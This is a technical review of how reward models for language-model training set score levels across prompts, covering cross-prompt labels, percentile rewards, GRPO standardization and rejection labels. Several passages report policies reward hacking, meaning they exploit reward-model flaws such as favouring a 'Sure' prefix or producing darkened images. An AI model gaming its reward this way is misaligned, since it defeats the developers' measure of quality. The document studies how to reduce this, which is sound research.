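The experiment used three open language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on demonstrations by GPT-4. These six base models answered prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model replaced the labelers. Its scores served as the true quality, or gold reward, and the simulation added errors according to the formula above. Sun and colleagues then trained small reward models on numerical summaries of the text, which took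 little compute, so they could repeat the experiment with different amounts of data, noise levels and random seeds. The paper's experiments, including those on other questions, total more than 12,000 runs.

One experiment tested each reward model by generating 500 responses to each test prompt, selecting the response the model scored highest, and measuring how much that response's gold reward exceeded the base model's. With 40,000 labels and β = 1, reward models trained on cross-prompt labels did better than those trained on same-prompt labels, for both datasets and all six base models.

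Two artificial conditions help explain the gain from cross-prompt labels. Sun and colleagues ranked ten responses to each prompt by gold reward. When they paired the two middle responses, which were nearly tied, same-prompt labels often produced reward models that brought no improvement, while cross-prompt labels worked much better. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt labels lost most of their advantage but did no obvious harm. Across all conditions, the gain was larger when same-prompt pairs were closer in gold reward.

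When both responses came from a single language model, randomly chosen pairs were nearly as close as the artificial near-ties, so Sun and colleagues expect the method to help in practice. It would probably help less on a dataset such as UltraFeedback, which collects responses from 17 models and so probably contains wider differences.

None of this tests whether scores became comparable across prompts. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change which of its 500 responses scores highest, so the experiment shows only that cross-prompt labels improved rankings within prompts. *Poolwise* sets up a more direct test, which selects a fixed number of responses from a pool covering many prompts and measures their quality. It also measures how much scores vary between prompts and how much they vary within them, then compares both with the variation in human ratings. If scores vary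 mostly between prompts and human ratings mostly within them, a score cutoff will select responses by prompt rather than by quality.

### What a labeler would have to judge

A person comparing two answers to the same tax question can look for the one with fewer mistakes. Comparing a tax answer with a birthday message requires some idea of how good each could have been. One labeler may reward the harder task, another the more polished text, and a third the more useful topic. Personal taste also matters more, since a labeler who enjoys reading about law may think better of any tax answer, which affects a comparison with a birthday message but not one between two tax answers. The labeler also has to read two prompts instead of one.

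The simulation uses the same β for both kinds of comparison, so it leaves all of this out. In the example with variances of 2 and 4, the accuracy advantage disappears if β falls from 1 to about 0.71 on cross-prompt pairs. People could easily lose that much precision on such an unfamiliar task, and only an experiment with human labelers could measure the loss.

Simulated labels have another weakness as evidence about levels. If the reward model that supplied them learned from same-prompt pairs, as most do, its own offsets come from generalization. A new reward model trained on its cross-prompt labels would then learn those offsets as if they were facts about quality. One possible compromise is to compare only responses to similar prompts, where a common standard is easier to apply. Sun and colleagues mention relative preference optimization, which uses such comparisons but trains the policy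 directly, without a separate reward model.

### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They formalize this requirement as order consistency, which applies to any two prompt-response pairs, including pairs with different prompts. The learned score must therefore be the same increasing function of the true reward for every prompt.

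Best-of-n sampling requires a reward model to rank responses correctly only within each prompt. A developer can also use the scores to keep the top tenth of a whole dataset if the ranking is right across prompts. Training a reward model on labels that compare responses to the same prompt justifies only uses that pick among responses to one prompt.

Policy training with a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Cubing the scores 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 8 and 27. The order stays the same, but the gap between the top two grows from 1 to 19, which drastically changes the optimal policy. Even without a penalty, the spread of scores affects how fast a policy learns.

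The formal guarantee is also weaker than the argument suggests. Sun and colleagues prove that a model which reproduces the labels will usually match the true order. But their theorem guarantees the correct order on roughly 80% of pairs only if the model agrees with nearly all the labels and the labelers are wrong less than 10% of the time on almost every pair. Their simulations used error rates of 5% to 38%.

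As an alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that take one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. They used the predicted log-odds of winning as the score. The classifiers generally found better responses than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a classifier's score has a definite zero, which marks a response with an even chance of winning. Such a response is roughly average for its prompt if its opponents all answered that prompt, or roughly average for the dataset if they came from the whole dataset. In the second case, zero means the same thing for every prompt. A classifier trained on cross-prompt labels therefore gives scores that can be interpreted on their own, somewhat like percentiles, although the experiment didn't test this use.

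### Centering the scores

Other methods keep same-prompt labels and set zero by convention. Hong and colleagues' batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization adds λ × (average score in the batch)² to the Bradley-Terry loss, where the average covers all chosen and rejected responses in a training batch and λ sets the penalty's strength. Zero then means the average score in the training data. The penalty hardly constrains individual prompts, since it is zero for a batch with one prompt at +3 and another at −3. Random batching does pull prompts slightly toward the same level. For a batch of B pairs, the expected penalty is λ × (squared overall average + variance of the pairs' average scores / B), so with 100 pairs this pull is a hundredth as strong as the pull of the overall average toward zero.

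Hong and colleagues wanted to stop the network's internal states from growing to very different sizes, which they blame for poor performance on unfamiliar data. As written, their penalty pulls equally on every response in a batch, in proportion to the batch average, although they describe it as pulling on each response in proportion to its own score. It therefore restrains an extreme score only as far as that score shifts the average.

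The penalty nevertheless changed accuracy on RM-Bench. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on the hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Hong and colleagues then trained a small policy with a reward model that used λ = 0.001. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for a policy trained with an unpenalized reward model, and its answers averaged 1,337 characters instead of 2,180. These results concern rankings and policy training, so they don't test whether score levels can be compared across prompts.

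In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues estimate a separate score offset for each prompt, because these offsets can damage policy training. An offset cancels only if the network adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt. But the network reads the prompt and response together, and in the training data, requests for technical articles are paired with technical articles, and requests for advertisements with advertisements. The network can therefore learn to add the offset according to the response's format. If technical articles have a high offset, a policy may get a higher score for writing one even when the user asked for an advertisement.

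Prompt bias calibration adds a second output to the reward model that predicts, from the prompt alone, the average score of responses to that prompt. An extra loss term penalizes the squared distance between this prediction and the scores of both responses in each pair. After training, the method subtracts the prediction from every score. In one example, the user asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A standard reward model scored a technical article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15, while the model trained with the new method scored them at −5.76 and −4.19, correctly ranking the advertisement higher.

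The subtraction can't have reversed that order, because it removes the same amount from every response to a prompt, so the change must come from training with the extra term. If the second output matched each pair's average exactly, that term would equal half the squared difference between the two scores. It would then penalize wide gaps without constraining the scores' overall level. The term therefore works partly as another way of keeping gaps small.

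Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they used the corrected reward model to train Llama 2 7B. The resulting policy scored higher than one from standard training on DROP, a reading test (31.6 versus 29.5), but lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (31.0 versus 31.7), and on MT-Bench, a conversation test (2.98 versus 3.09). The reward model's accuracy on chat pairs also dropped, from 89.7% to 74.0%. A version that also corrects for length did better, with 88% to 90% accuracy on chat pairs at moderate settings and an MT-Bench rating of 3.67.

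After the subtraction, a score of zero means an average response to that prompt. In the opening example, both prompts would get scores of −1, 0 and 1, and a cutoff of 0.5 would keep the best answer to each. But the scores would be the same if the tax answers deserved ratings of only 1, 2 and 3. The cutoff would then keep a tax answer rated 3 and discard a birthday message rated 4. Subtracting each prompt's average removes any real difference in quality between prompts along with the arbitrary offsets.

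Mao and colleagues separate the contributions of prompt and response differently, by splitting the score gap and leaving the level alone. Their prompt-free gap is the part of the gap that would remain if the prompt were unknown. To find it, they consider all the prompts that could plausibly have led to the same two responses, and search for the amount g that satisfies

average over those prompts of σ(gap − g) = 1/2.

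Suppose the score gap between two responses is 3 under one prompt and 1 under another, and the prompts are equally plausible. The prompt-free gap g is then the average, 2, and the prompt-related parts are +1 and −1. Mao and colleagues tested this on a dataset they built so that labelers' chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs, and the resulting preference for length showed up in the prompt-free gap. Their training method concentrates on pairs whose prompt-free gap is still small and postpones the others, so that training reinforces such shortcuts less. They report that it improved both the reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data and the trained policy. The method can make gaps depend more on the prompt, but it can't make score levels comparable across prompts, because the prompt offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

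## Scoring a response against reference responses

Centering a prompt's scores removes the prompt offset but leaves their spread unchanged. If a reward model's scores run from −1 to 1 on one prompt and from −5 to 5 on another, a centered score of 1 means the best answer on the first prompt but only a slightly above-average answer on the second. Several methods deal with both offset and spread by comparing each response with other responses to the same prompt.

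### The percentile score

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, a paper from Google, replace the raw score with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that the response beats:

percentile(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)),

where z is a response drawn from the reference policy. They call this the calibrated reward, but it is unrelated to gap calibration. A response "beats" another if the reward model scores it higher by any margin at all.

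Applying an increasing function to the raw scores, such as adding an offset, doubling them or cubing them, doesn't change the percentile, because it never changes which of two scores is larger. This holds even if the function varies from prompt to prompt. The reference policy's own percentiles are also spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, as long as ties are rare. For example, 30% of its responses rank in the bottom 30%, so 30% have a percentile of at most 0.3.

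The even spread gives the penalty coefficient β a fixed meaning. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(percentile/β) / Z, and Z is now the same for every prompt:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. The optimal policy then makes the top response 10 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the median response about a fifteenth as likely. The reward model ranks the optimal policy's responses above the reference policy's 90% of the time, and the KL divergence between the two policies is 1.3. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the win rate and the divergence don't depend on the reward model or the reference policy. With raw scores, the same β could change the policy a lot on one prompt and barely affect it on another.

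Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the known value of Z to train a policy on single responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs pairs of responses to cancel Z, which is normally unknown. Estimating Z from raw scores is impractical if a few rare responses score very high. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Because Z is known when scores are percentiles, they can compute how much more likely each response should become and train the policy to match. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate was 20.9% before training, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after the new method. The reward there was the share of tests that the code passed, so this result supports the training method but isn't evidence about learned reward models.

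### InfAlign's procedure

Balashankar and colleagues estimate percentiles by sampling:

1. Before training, draw K = 100 responses to each training prompt from the reference policy, score them and store the sorted scores.
2. During training, score each new response from the policy and find the share of stored scores that it exceeds, counting a tie as half.
3. If the finished policy will be used in a special way, apply a function suited to that use.
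4. Use the result as the reward in proximal policy optimization (PPO), with the usual KL penalty.

The third step was the paper's main purpose. A developer who plans to use best-of-4 sampling cares about the best of four answers rather than the average one. For this case, Balashankar and colleagues use exp(10u), where u is the percentile, so moving from the 90th percentile to the 100th adds more reward than moving from 0 to the 90th. For safety, where an attacker might sample four answers and keep the worst, they use −exp(−10u), which mainly rewards avoiding the lowest percentiles.

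With K samples per prompt, the estimated percentiles of all responses to a prompt are within √(ln(2/δ) / (2K)) of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 samples and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.14. Reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 18,000 samples per prompt.

Near the top of the scale, typical errors are smaller, but 100 samples can't distinguish excellent responses from one another. A response at the true 99.5th percentile beats all 100 samples 61% of the time, and then gets the same score of 1 as anything better. With exact percentiles and β = 0.01, the lowest value in the experiments, 63% of the optimal policy's responses would rank in the reference policy's top 1%. Most of these would be tied or nearly tied when scored against 100 samples, so the small sample unintentionally limits optimization.

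Balashankar and colleagues estimate that the sampling takes 29% of total training time. They count 100 forward passes per prompt for the sampling and 240 for training (80 rounds, each taking as long as three forward passes), so the share is 100/340. With 10 rounds, it would be 77%.

### What the experiments measured

To show that raw scores need this treatment, Balashankar and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They scored 100 reference-policy responses to each of 10 random test prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. If scores behaved like percentiles, the points for every prompt would lie on the same diagonal line. On most prompts the points were far from that line, and the distance varied by prompt.

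Balashankar and colleagues call this miscalibration, but Bradley-Terry training gives no reason to expect a straight line. Answers to some prompts differ more in quality than answers to others, and a reward model whose score gaps were perfectly calibrated would spread its scores more widely on those prompts. The differences in spread that the test finds are therefore not necessarily errors.

They then trained policies on three tasks and judged the results with a larger reward model, which agreed with human labels about 77% of the time. Using percentiles alone, they got better win rates at a given KL divergence than earlier methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summarizing Reddit posts. With the exponential functions, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than the best earlier method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization. On harmlessness, the worst-of-4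 win rate was up to 5% higher.

The best-of-4 gains come partly from the exponential function, which was chosen for best-of-4 sampling, so the results without it are a cleaner test of percentiles. The judge was trained on the same datasets as the reward model, so it may share some of the reward model's biases.

In an appendix, Balashankar and colleagues report evidence that calibration reduces reward hacking, which is the exploitation of flaws in the reward. They added a phrase, such as "Sure" in the helpfulness data, to the start of every preferred response in the training data and to the start of the rejected responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test than uncalibrated ones.

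Converting scores to percentiles can't explain this, because it preserves the order of responses to a prompt, apart from creating ties, and so can't correct a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly. The calibrated models in this test must have differed in their training. If a reward model has learned to favor "Sure", a response that starts with it gets an inflated percentile as well as an inflated score. Percentiles can limit how strongly policy training reinforces such an error, but the appendix experiment doesn't test this because it involves no policy training.

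### Measuring the lead over a reference

Percentiles discard how far ahead a response is. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep part of that information. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. They want a policy that produces each response in proportion to its original probability times its probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β. The optimal policy multiplies original probabilities by exp(reward/β), so the reward has to be

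log σ(r − r_ref).

Subtracting the reference score removes the prompt offset. The logarithm makes the reward rise almost one-for-one with the raw score below the reference and flatten out above it. Raising the raw score from 4 points below the reference to the reference score adds 3.3 to the reward, while raising it another 4 points adds only 0.7.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare two responses, one that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by 10, although a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01.

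The reference determines where the reward starts to flatten. For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on each prompt, based on 64 samples. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that."

In their experiments, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates than policies trained on raw scores at every level of KL divergence. They also produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores, and relied less on features that the reward models scored too highly, such as list formatting. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected, because shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount doesn't change the optimal policy. Taking log σ of the uncentered score made results worse, because the flattening then starts at an arbitrary point on each prompt.

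*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and averages σ(r − r_ref) over one or more reference responses. The result is a softer percentile, in which each comparison counts as the predicted probability of winning rather than as a win or a loss. Multiplying all raw scores by a large number would push every probability to 0 or 1 and turn the average into an ordinary percentile. Both sigmoid methods therefore depend on the scale of the raw scores, and a reward model whose score gaps are too wide will reach the flat part of the curve too early.

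Fu and colleagues used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter policy on each of several versions of the same reward. After one pass over the data, they compared each trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on AlpacaEval, using another language model as the judge and adjusting for length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
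| Log-sigmoid around the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid around reference responses | 70.8% |

The collapse with raw scores shows that the KL penalty was weak in this setup. In a related run, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method barely improves the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

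One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, while σ(r) with no reference did much worse. The predicted probability of beating the reference also tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, but above that it predicted wins poorly.

### Standardizing within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, compares responses with one another instead of with stored references. For each prompt, the current policy produces a group of responses. The training signal for each response, called its advantage, is

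advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean removes the offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The relative sizes of the gaps remain, so a response that scores far above the rest still stands out, which it wouldn't with percentiles. But in a group of two, standardization keeps only the sign of the score gap, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes.

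This example compares the methods on two prompts with four answers each. The answers to the first are nearly tied, with scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The answers to the second score −3, −1, 1 and 3. The table gives the difference in reward between the best and worst answers to each prompt. The log-sigmoid row uses the second-best answer as the reference, and the percentile and sigmoid rows compare each answer with the other three.

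| Method | Near ties | Wide gaps | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.3 | 6 | Order, gaps and offset | Nothing |
| Percentile | 1 | 1 | Order | Offset and all gap sizes |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.15 | 3.9 | Order and gaps below the reference | Offset and most of the gaps above the reference |
| Average sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.91 | Order and gaps close to the references | Offset and most of the gaps far from the references |
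| Group standardization | 2.7 | 2.7 | Order and relative gap sizes | Offset and overall scale |

Percentiles and standardization treat the two prompts identically, so they give a trivial difference as much weight as a large one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO*. They studied image generators, where reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images of the same prompt. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies these differences, and training then optimizes for quirks of the reward model. With one reward model, scores kept rising while the images grew unnaturally dark.

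To fix this, they compare every pair of images in a group with a separate preference model and use each image's win rate as its reward. But they then standardize the win rates. If the comparisons put four images in a consistent order, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 no matter how close the images are in quality, and the advantages are as large as before. A group of near ties still gets a full-sized update, so any improvement must come from more reliable comparisons or more evenly spaced rewards.

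Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. If answers are either right or wrong and the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) for each unit of improvement in p. The weight is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and weights all improvements equally.

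Balashankar and colleagues compared InfAlign with a simplified version of GRPO, using 100 responses per prompt for both. Standard win rates were similar, but InfAlign did better in best-of-4 sampling, for which it had a special function. Fu and colleagues found that their sigmoid helped less under GRPO than under PPO. For one base model, it reduced the late decline in win rate, so the final rate was 62% instead of 52%. For another, the final rate was 81% with the sigmoid and 84% without it. They suspect that much of the benefit under PPO comes from stabilizing the critic, a second network that predicts future reward. GRPO doesn't use a critic.

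### Putting several rewards on one scale

Developers often want to combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Adding their raw scores gives more weight to the model whose scores differ more between responses, and it lets a very high score on one quality make up for a poor score on another.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues add log-sigmoid rewards instead. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the total is the log-probability that the response is good in every respect, assuming that people judge each quality independently. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, but their probabilities of being good on both are 81% and 45%, so the more balanced response gets the higher reward.

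Transforming a single reward can't affect best-of-n sampling, but transforming several rewards before adding them can change how the responses rank. In tests with up to 191 samples per prompt, the log-sigmoid sum selected responses above the reference policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores did.

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages win rates instead of multiplying probabilities. Its method, CaPO, generates 16 images per prompt and averages each image's predicted probabilities of beating each of the other 15. It does this separately with three reward models, for general preference, match with the prompt and visual appeal, and then averages the three results.

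Averaging win rates lets a high one offset a low one more than multiplying them does. A response with win rates of 100% and 10% has a higher average than one with 50% on both (55% against 50%), but a lower product (10% against 25%). This may be acceptable for beauty and accuracy in an image, but less so for helpfulness and harmlessness. CaPO chooses its training pairs more strictly, taking preferred images from those that no other image matches or exceeds on all three measures, and rejected images from the opposite extreme.

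Putting scores on a common range from 0 to 1 also doesn't guarantee them equal influence, because the conversion implicitly weights them. The score for matching the prompt is a probability, which Lee and colleagues convert into a win rate by dividing one image's score by the sum of both. An image scoring 0.9 then has a 53% chance of beating one that scores 0.8. Visual appeal runs from 1 to 10, and they apply σ to the gap between the two scores, so a half-point lead gives a 62% chance of winning.

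After training on all three rewards, the image generator SDXL beat its original version 79% of the time on visual appeal, 61% on general preference and 55% on matching the prompt. Hidden weights may not be the main cause of this imbalance, because DPO, which uses only the order within each pair, also reached 79% on visual appeal when Lee and colleagues used it with the same pair selection. In a study with 200 images, people preferred the trained model's images to the original's 54.5% of the time, a much smaller gain than the visual appeal score implies.

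### The best of a hundred bad answers

A percentile compares a response only with what the reference policy can produce. If all 100 stored answers to a hard tax question are wrong, the most fluent one still ranks at the top. Training at β = 0.1 then makes that answer ten times as likely, the same increase it gives an excellent birthday message.

Policy training compares only responses to the same prompt, so preferring the least bad answer isn't harmful in itself. But the ranking of equally wrong answers depends mostly on style and noise, and percentiles stretch those differences over the full range from 0 to 1. Averaged sigmoids stay close to 0.5 if the reward model gives the answers nearly equal scores, so the policy hardly changes.

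In experiments with GRPO, this stretching has made training collapse. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language model agents that got a small extra reward for accurate predictions while learning tasks at which they rarely succeeded. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed only in the extra reward, and standardization scaled that difference up to a full-sized advantage. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation, or dropping groups in which every attempt failed, can prevent the collapse.

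With right-or-wrong rewards, the loss of level means that groups of all-wrong and all-correct answers both produce advantages of zero, so the policy learns nothing from either. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%.

A data filter with a cutoff at the 90th percentile keeps about a tenth of the reference policy's answers to every prompt, even if all of them are wrong, and discards the rest even if all are excellent. Percentiles also change with the reference policy. An answer that beats 95% of a weak model's responses may beat only 40% of a stronger model's.

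The 85th-percentile reference in the log-sigmoid method has the same weakness, because it comes from the policy's own samples. The quality of the stock refusal doesn't depend on what the policy can do. A score above the refusal's means the reward model prefers the answer to no answer. That is a sensible standard for a dangerous request, but a very low one for a tax question, where a confident wrong answer may well outscore a refusal. Deciding whether an answer is acceptable in absolute terms requires a different kind of label.

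## Teaching a reward model what is good enough

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let labelers reject every response, so they no longer have to choose the better of two wrong answers. Economists who model consumer choice call this an outside option, because it corresponds to leaving a shop without buying anything.

### How rejection fixes the zero

Each response i has a utility u(i), and rejecting everything has a utility C that depends on the prompt. Rho and Lee assume independent Gumbel noise, which also leads to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of picking response i out of J responses then follows the Plackett-Luce formula, with rejection as one more item:

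exp(u(i)) / (exp(C) + exp(u(1)) + … + exp(u(J))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(C), and writing r(i) for u(i) − C, gives

P(pick i) = exp(r(i)) / (1 + exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(J)))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(J))).

Rejection now has a fixed score of zero, so adding a constant to all response scores for one prompt changes how often the model predicts labelers will reject both responses. The data therefore determine the prompt offset. For example, the model predicts that labelers will reject both responses 79% of the time if two tax answers each score −2, and 6% of the time if two birthday messages each score 2.

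The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(r(i)), so a score is the log-odds of picking the response rather than rejecting everything. Labelers who saw only one response would accept it 50% of the time if it scored 0 and 73% of the time if it scored 1. A positive score therefore means that most labelers would find the response acceptable for its prompt. The quality needed for a positive score depends on the prompt, because C varies. Rho and Lee expect labelers to be stricter about factual questions than about creative writing. Their model learns only how far a response is above or below the standard, not what the standard is.

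### What the zero depends on

This result depends on the assumption that the noise is independent across responses. Suppose ten responses each score −1. A labeler who sees only one of them would reject it 73% of the time, but the formula predicts that a labeler who sees all ten will reject them all only 21% of the time, because each response adds an independent chance of acceptance. If all ten repeat the same mistake about tax law, a labeler who rejects one will probably reject the rest. Rho and Lee acknowledge that similar responses would call for a richer model of the noise.

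The mix of labels also affects the scores, so Rho and Lee warn against resampling the dataset when one label is rare, as developers often do. Suppose labelers choosing between two responses reject both 20% of the time, and a developer resamples until rejections make up a third of the data. The odds of picking a given response rather than rejecting both halve, so every score drops by log 2, or 0.69. A response that half of labelers would accept would then be scored as unacceptable. The shift is the same for every response, so a developer who knows the original proportions can undo it.

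One threshold is enough only because the model fixes the amount of noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict both an average quality and a spread for each response. For these models, comparisons determine neither the level of the scores nor their unit, since multiplying all averages and spreads by the same positive number changes no predicted preference. Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds determine both the level and the unit. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the noise is Gaussian. If 84% of judgments put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its average and spread must both be 1. If only 69% put it above 0, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2.

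Fang and colleagues get such labels cheaply by splitting the scores of another reward model or an AI judge at two quantiles. If that reward model was trained on same-prompt comparisons, its prompt offsets carry over into the labels.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies an earlier version of the idea to harm. Labelers judged which of two responses was more harmful and also marked each one as safe or unsafe. The cost model, which scores harmfulness, treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response that scores zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe. The two kinds of label can conflict. In an example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a safe response is repeatedly judged more harmful than an even safer one, whose score is fixed at −0.9. The first response's best-fitting score is then about 0.1, on the unsafe side. If training could also lower the safer response's score, both could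 stay on the safe side.

### Stopping when a response is good enough

A percentile score always puts some response at the top, but a score with a meaningful zero allows best-of-n sampling to stop early or return nothing. Rho and Lee split a budget of, say, 32 responses into two batches of 16. After each batch, they check whether the best response so far scores above a threshold, and return it if it does. If no response passes after either batch, the system can decline to answer or hand the request to a person.

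A threshold of zero saves the most time, but it lets through more bad responses as n grows. Suppose every response to a hard prompt is bad, and the reward model mistakenly scores 2% of them above zero. If the errors are independent, the best of 32 responses passes the threshold 48% of the time.

Rho and Lee's stricter setting therefore raises the threshold with the number of samples. If F(t) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score t or less, the chance that N responses all score t or less is F(t)^N. They choose the threshold τ so that

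F(τ)^N = F(0),

which gives the best of N responses the same chance of passing as one response has at a threshold of zero. In the example, the threshold for 32 responses is the score that only 0.06% of responses exceed. This equality holds for a single check. With two batches, a bad response has about 1.5 times that chance of passing at one check or the other, and with eight batches about 2.7 times.

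To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee drew 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and counted the positive scores. They classed a prompt as hard if at most one of its 150 responses scored positive, a count too low to fit a 5% rate of acceptable responses. Because the count uses the reward model's own scores, this method misses prompts where the model overrates many bad responses, even though those prompts most need a stricter threshold.

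### A test with simulated labelers

The experiment used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. Rho and Lee trained a small language model to write positive reviews, gave it the openings of 12,000 negative ones, and generated two continuations of each. The classifier's probability that a continuation was positive, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, served as its true utility. Rejecting both continuations had a utility of 0. They added Gumbel noise to all three options, recorded the highest as the choice, and trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices. The noise was large relative to the utilities, so a simulated labeler facing two continuations with the lowest possible utility still picked one of them 42% of the time.

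| Method, up to 32 responses per prompt | Bad responses accepted | Good responses turned down | Share of accepted responses that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of zero | 210 | 74 | 88.0% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of zero | 225 | 73 | 87.0% |
| Two batches of 16, raised thresholds | 63 | 548 | 94.3% |

With standard best-of-n sampling, the number of bad responses accepted rose from 104 for one sample to 210 for 32, even though average quality improved. Stopping at the first batch with a positive score cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. The raised thresholds, 0.60 after 16 responses and 0.75 after 32, cut the number of bad responses accepted by 70%, but they turned down more than seven times as many good ones. (The full counts for each method add up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts.)

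All three methods used the same reward model, so the experiment compares thresholds and stopping rules but doesn't show that a developer needs rejection labels to set a good threshold. Rejection also had the same utility on every prompt, so a Bradley-Terry model with one cutoff, fitted on a few labeled reviews, might have done as well. The advantage of learning a separate standard for each prompt would appear only in a test where the standard differs between prompts.

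### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

Developers can also get a level by asking people to rate each response on a fixed scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA compared such ratings with preferences on the same prompts and responses. Three to five annotators per prompt rated two responses on five qualities, including helpfulness, then said which one they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. This was effectively an outside option, and the researchers discarded the judgments that used it.

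They also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair, and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, largely because this filtering removed the disagreements. They used the remaining 7,118 pairs to train and validate reward models based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

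| Training labels | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, standard Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Preferences weighted by strength, then ratings | 92.2 |
| Ratings, then preferences inferred from the ratings | 92.9 |

Ratings and preferences worked about equally well once the loss took the strength of each preference into account. Adding direct preferences to a ratings model improved it, but adding preferences inferred from ratings did not, so comparing responses seems to have led annotators to notice things their ratings didn't capture. In the raw data, too, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The differences in the table are small, though, and Wang,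 Bukharin and colleagues chose among several checkpoints of each model by RewardBench score, so a few tenths of a point mean little.

RewardBench tests only how models rank responses, but the models differed far more in the levels of their scores. The ratings model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, the range of the labels, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Training this model on preferences and then extrapolating the resulting change in its weights produced the most accurate model, raising the RewardBench score to 94.1. These later steps also removed the level that the ratings had supplied. The final model's scores for responses in the benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

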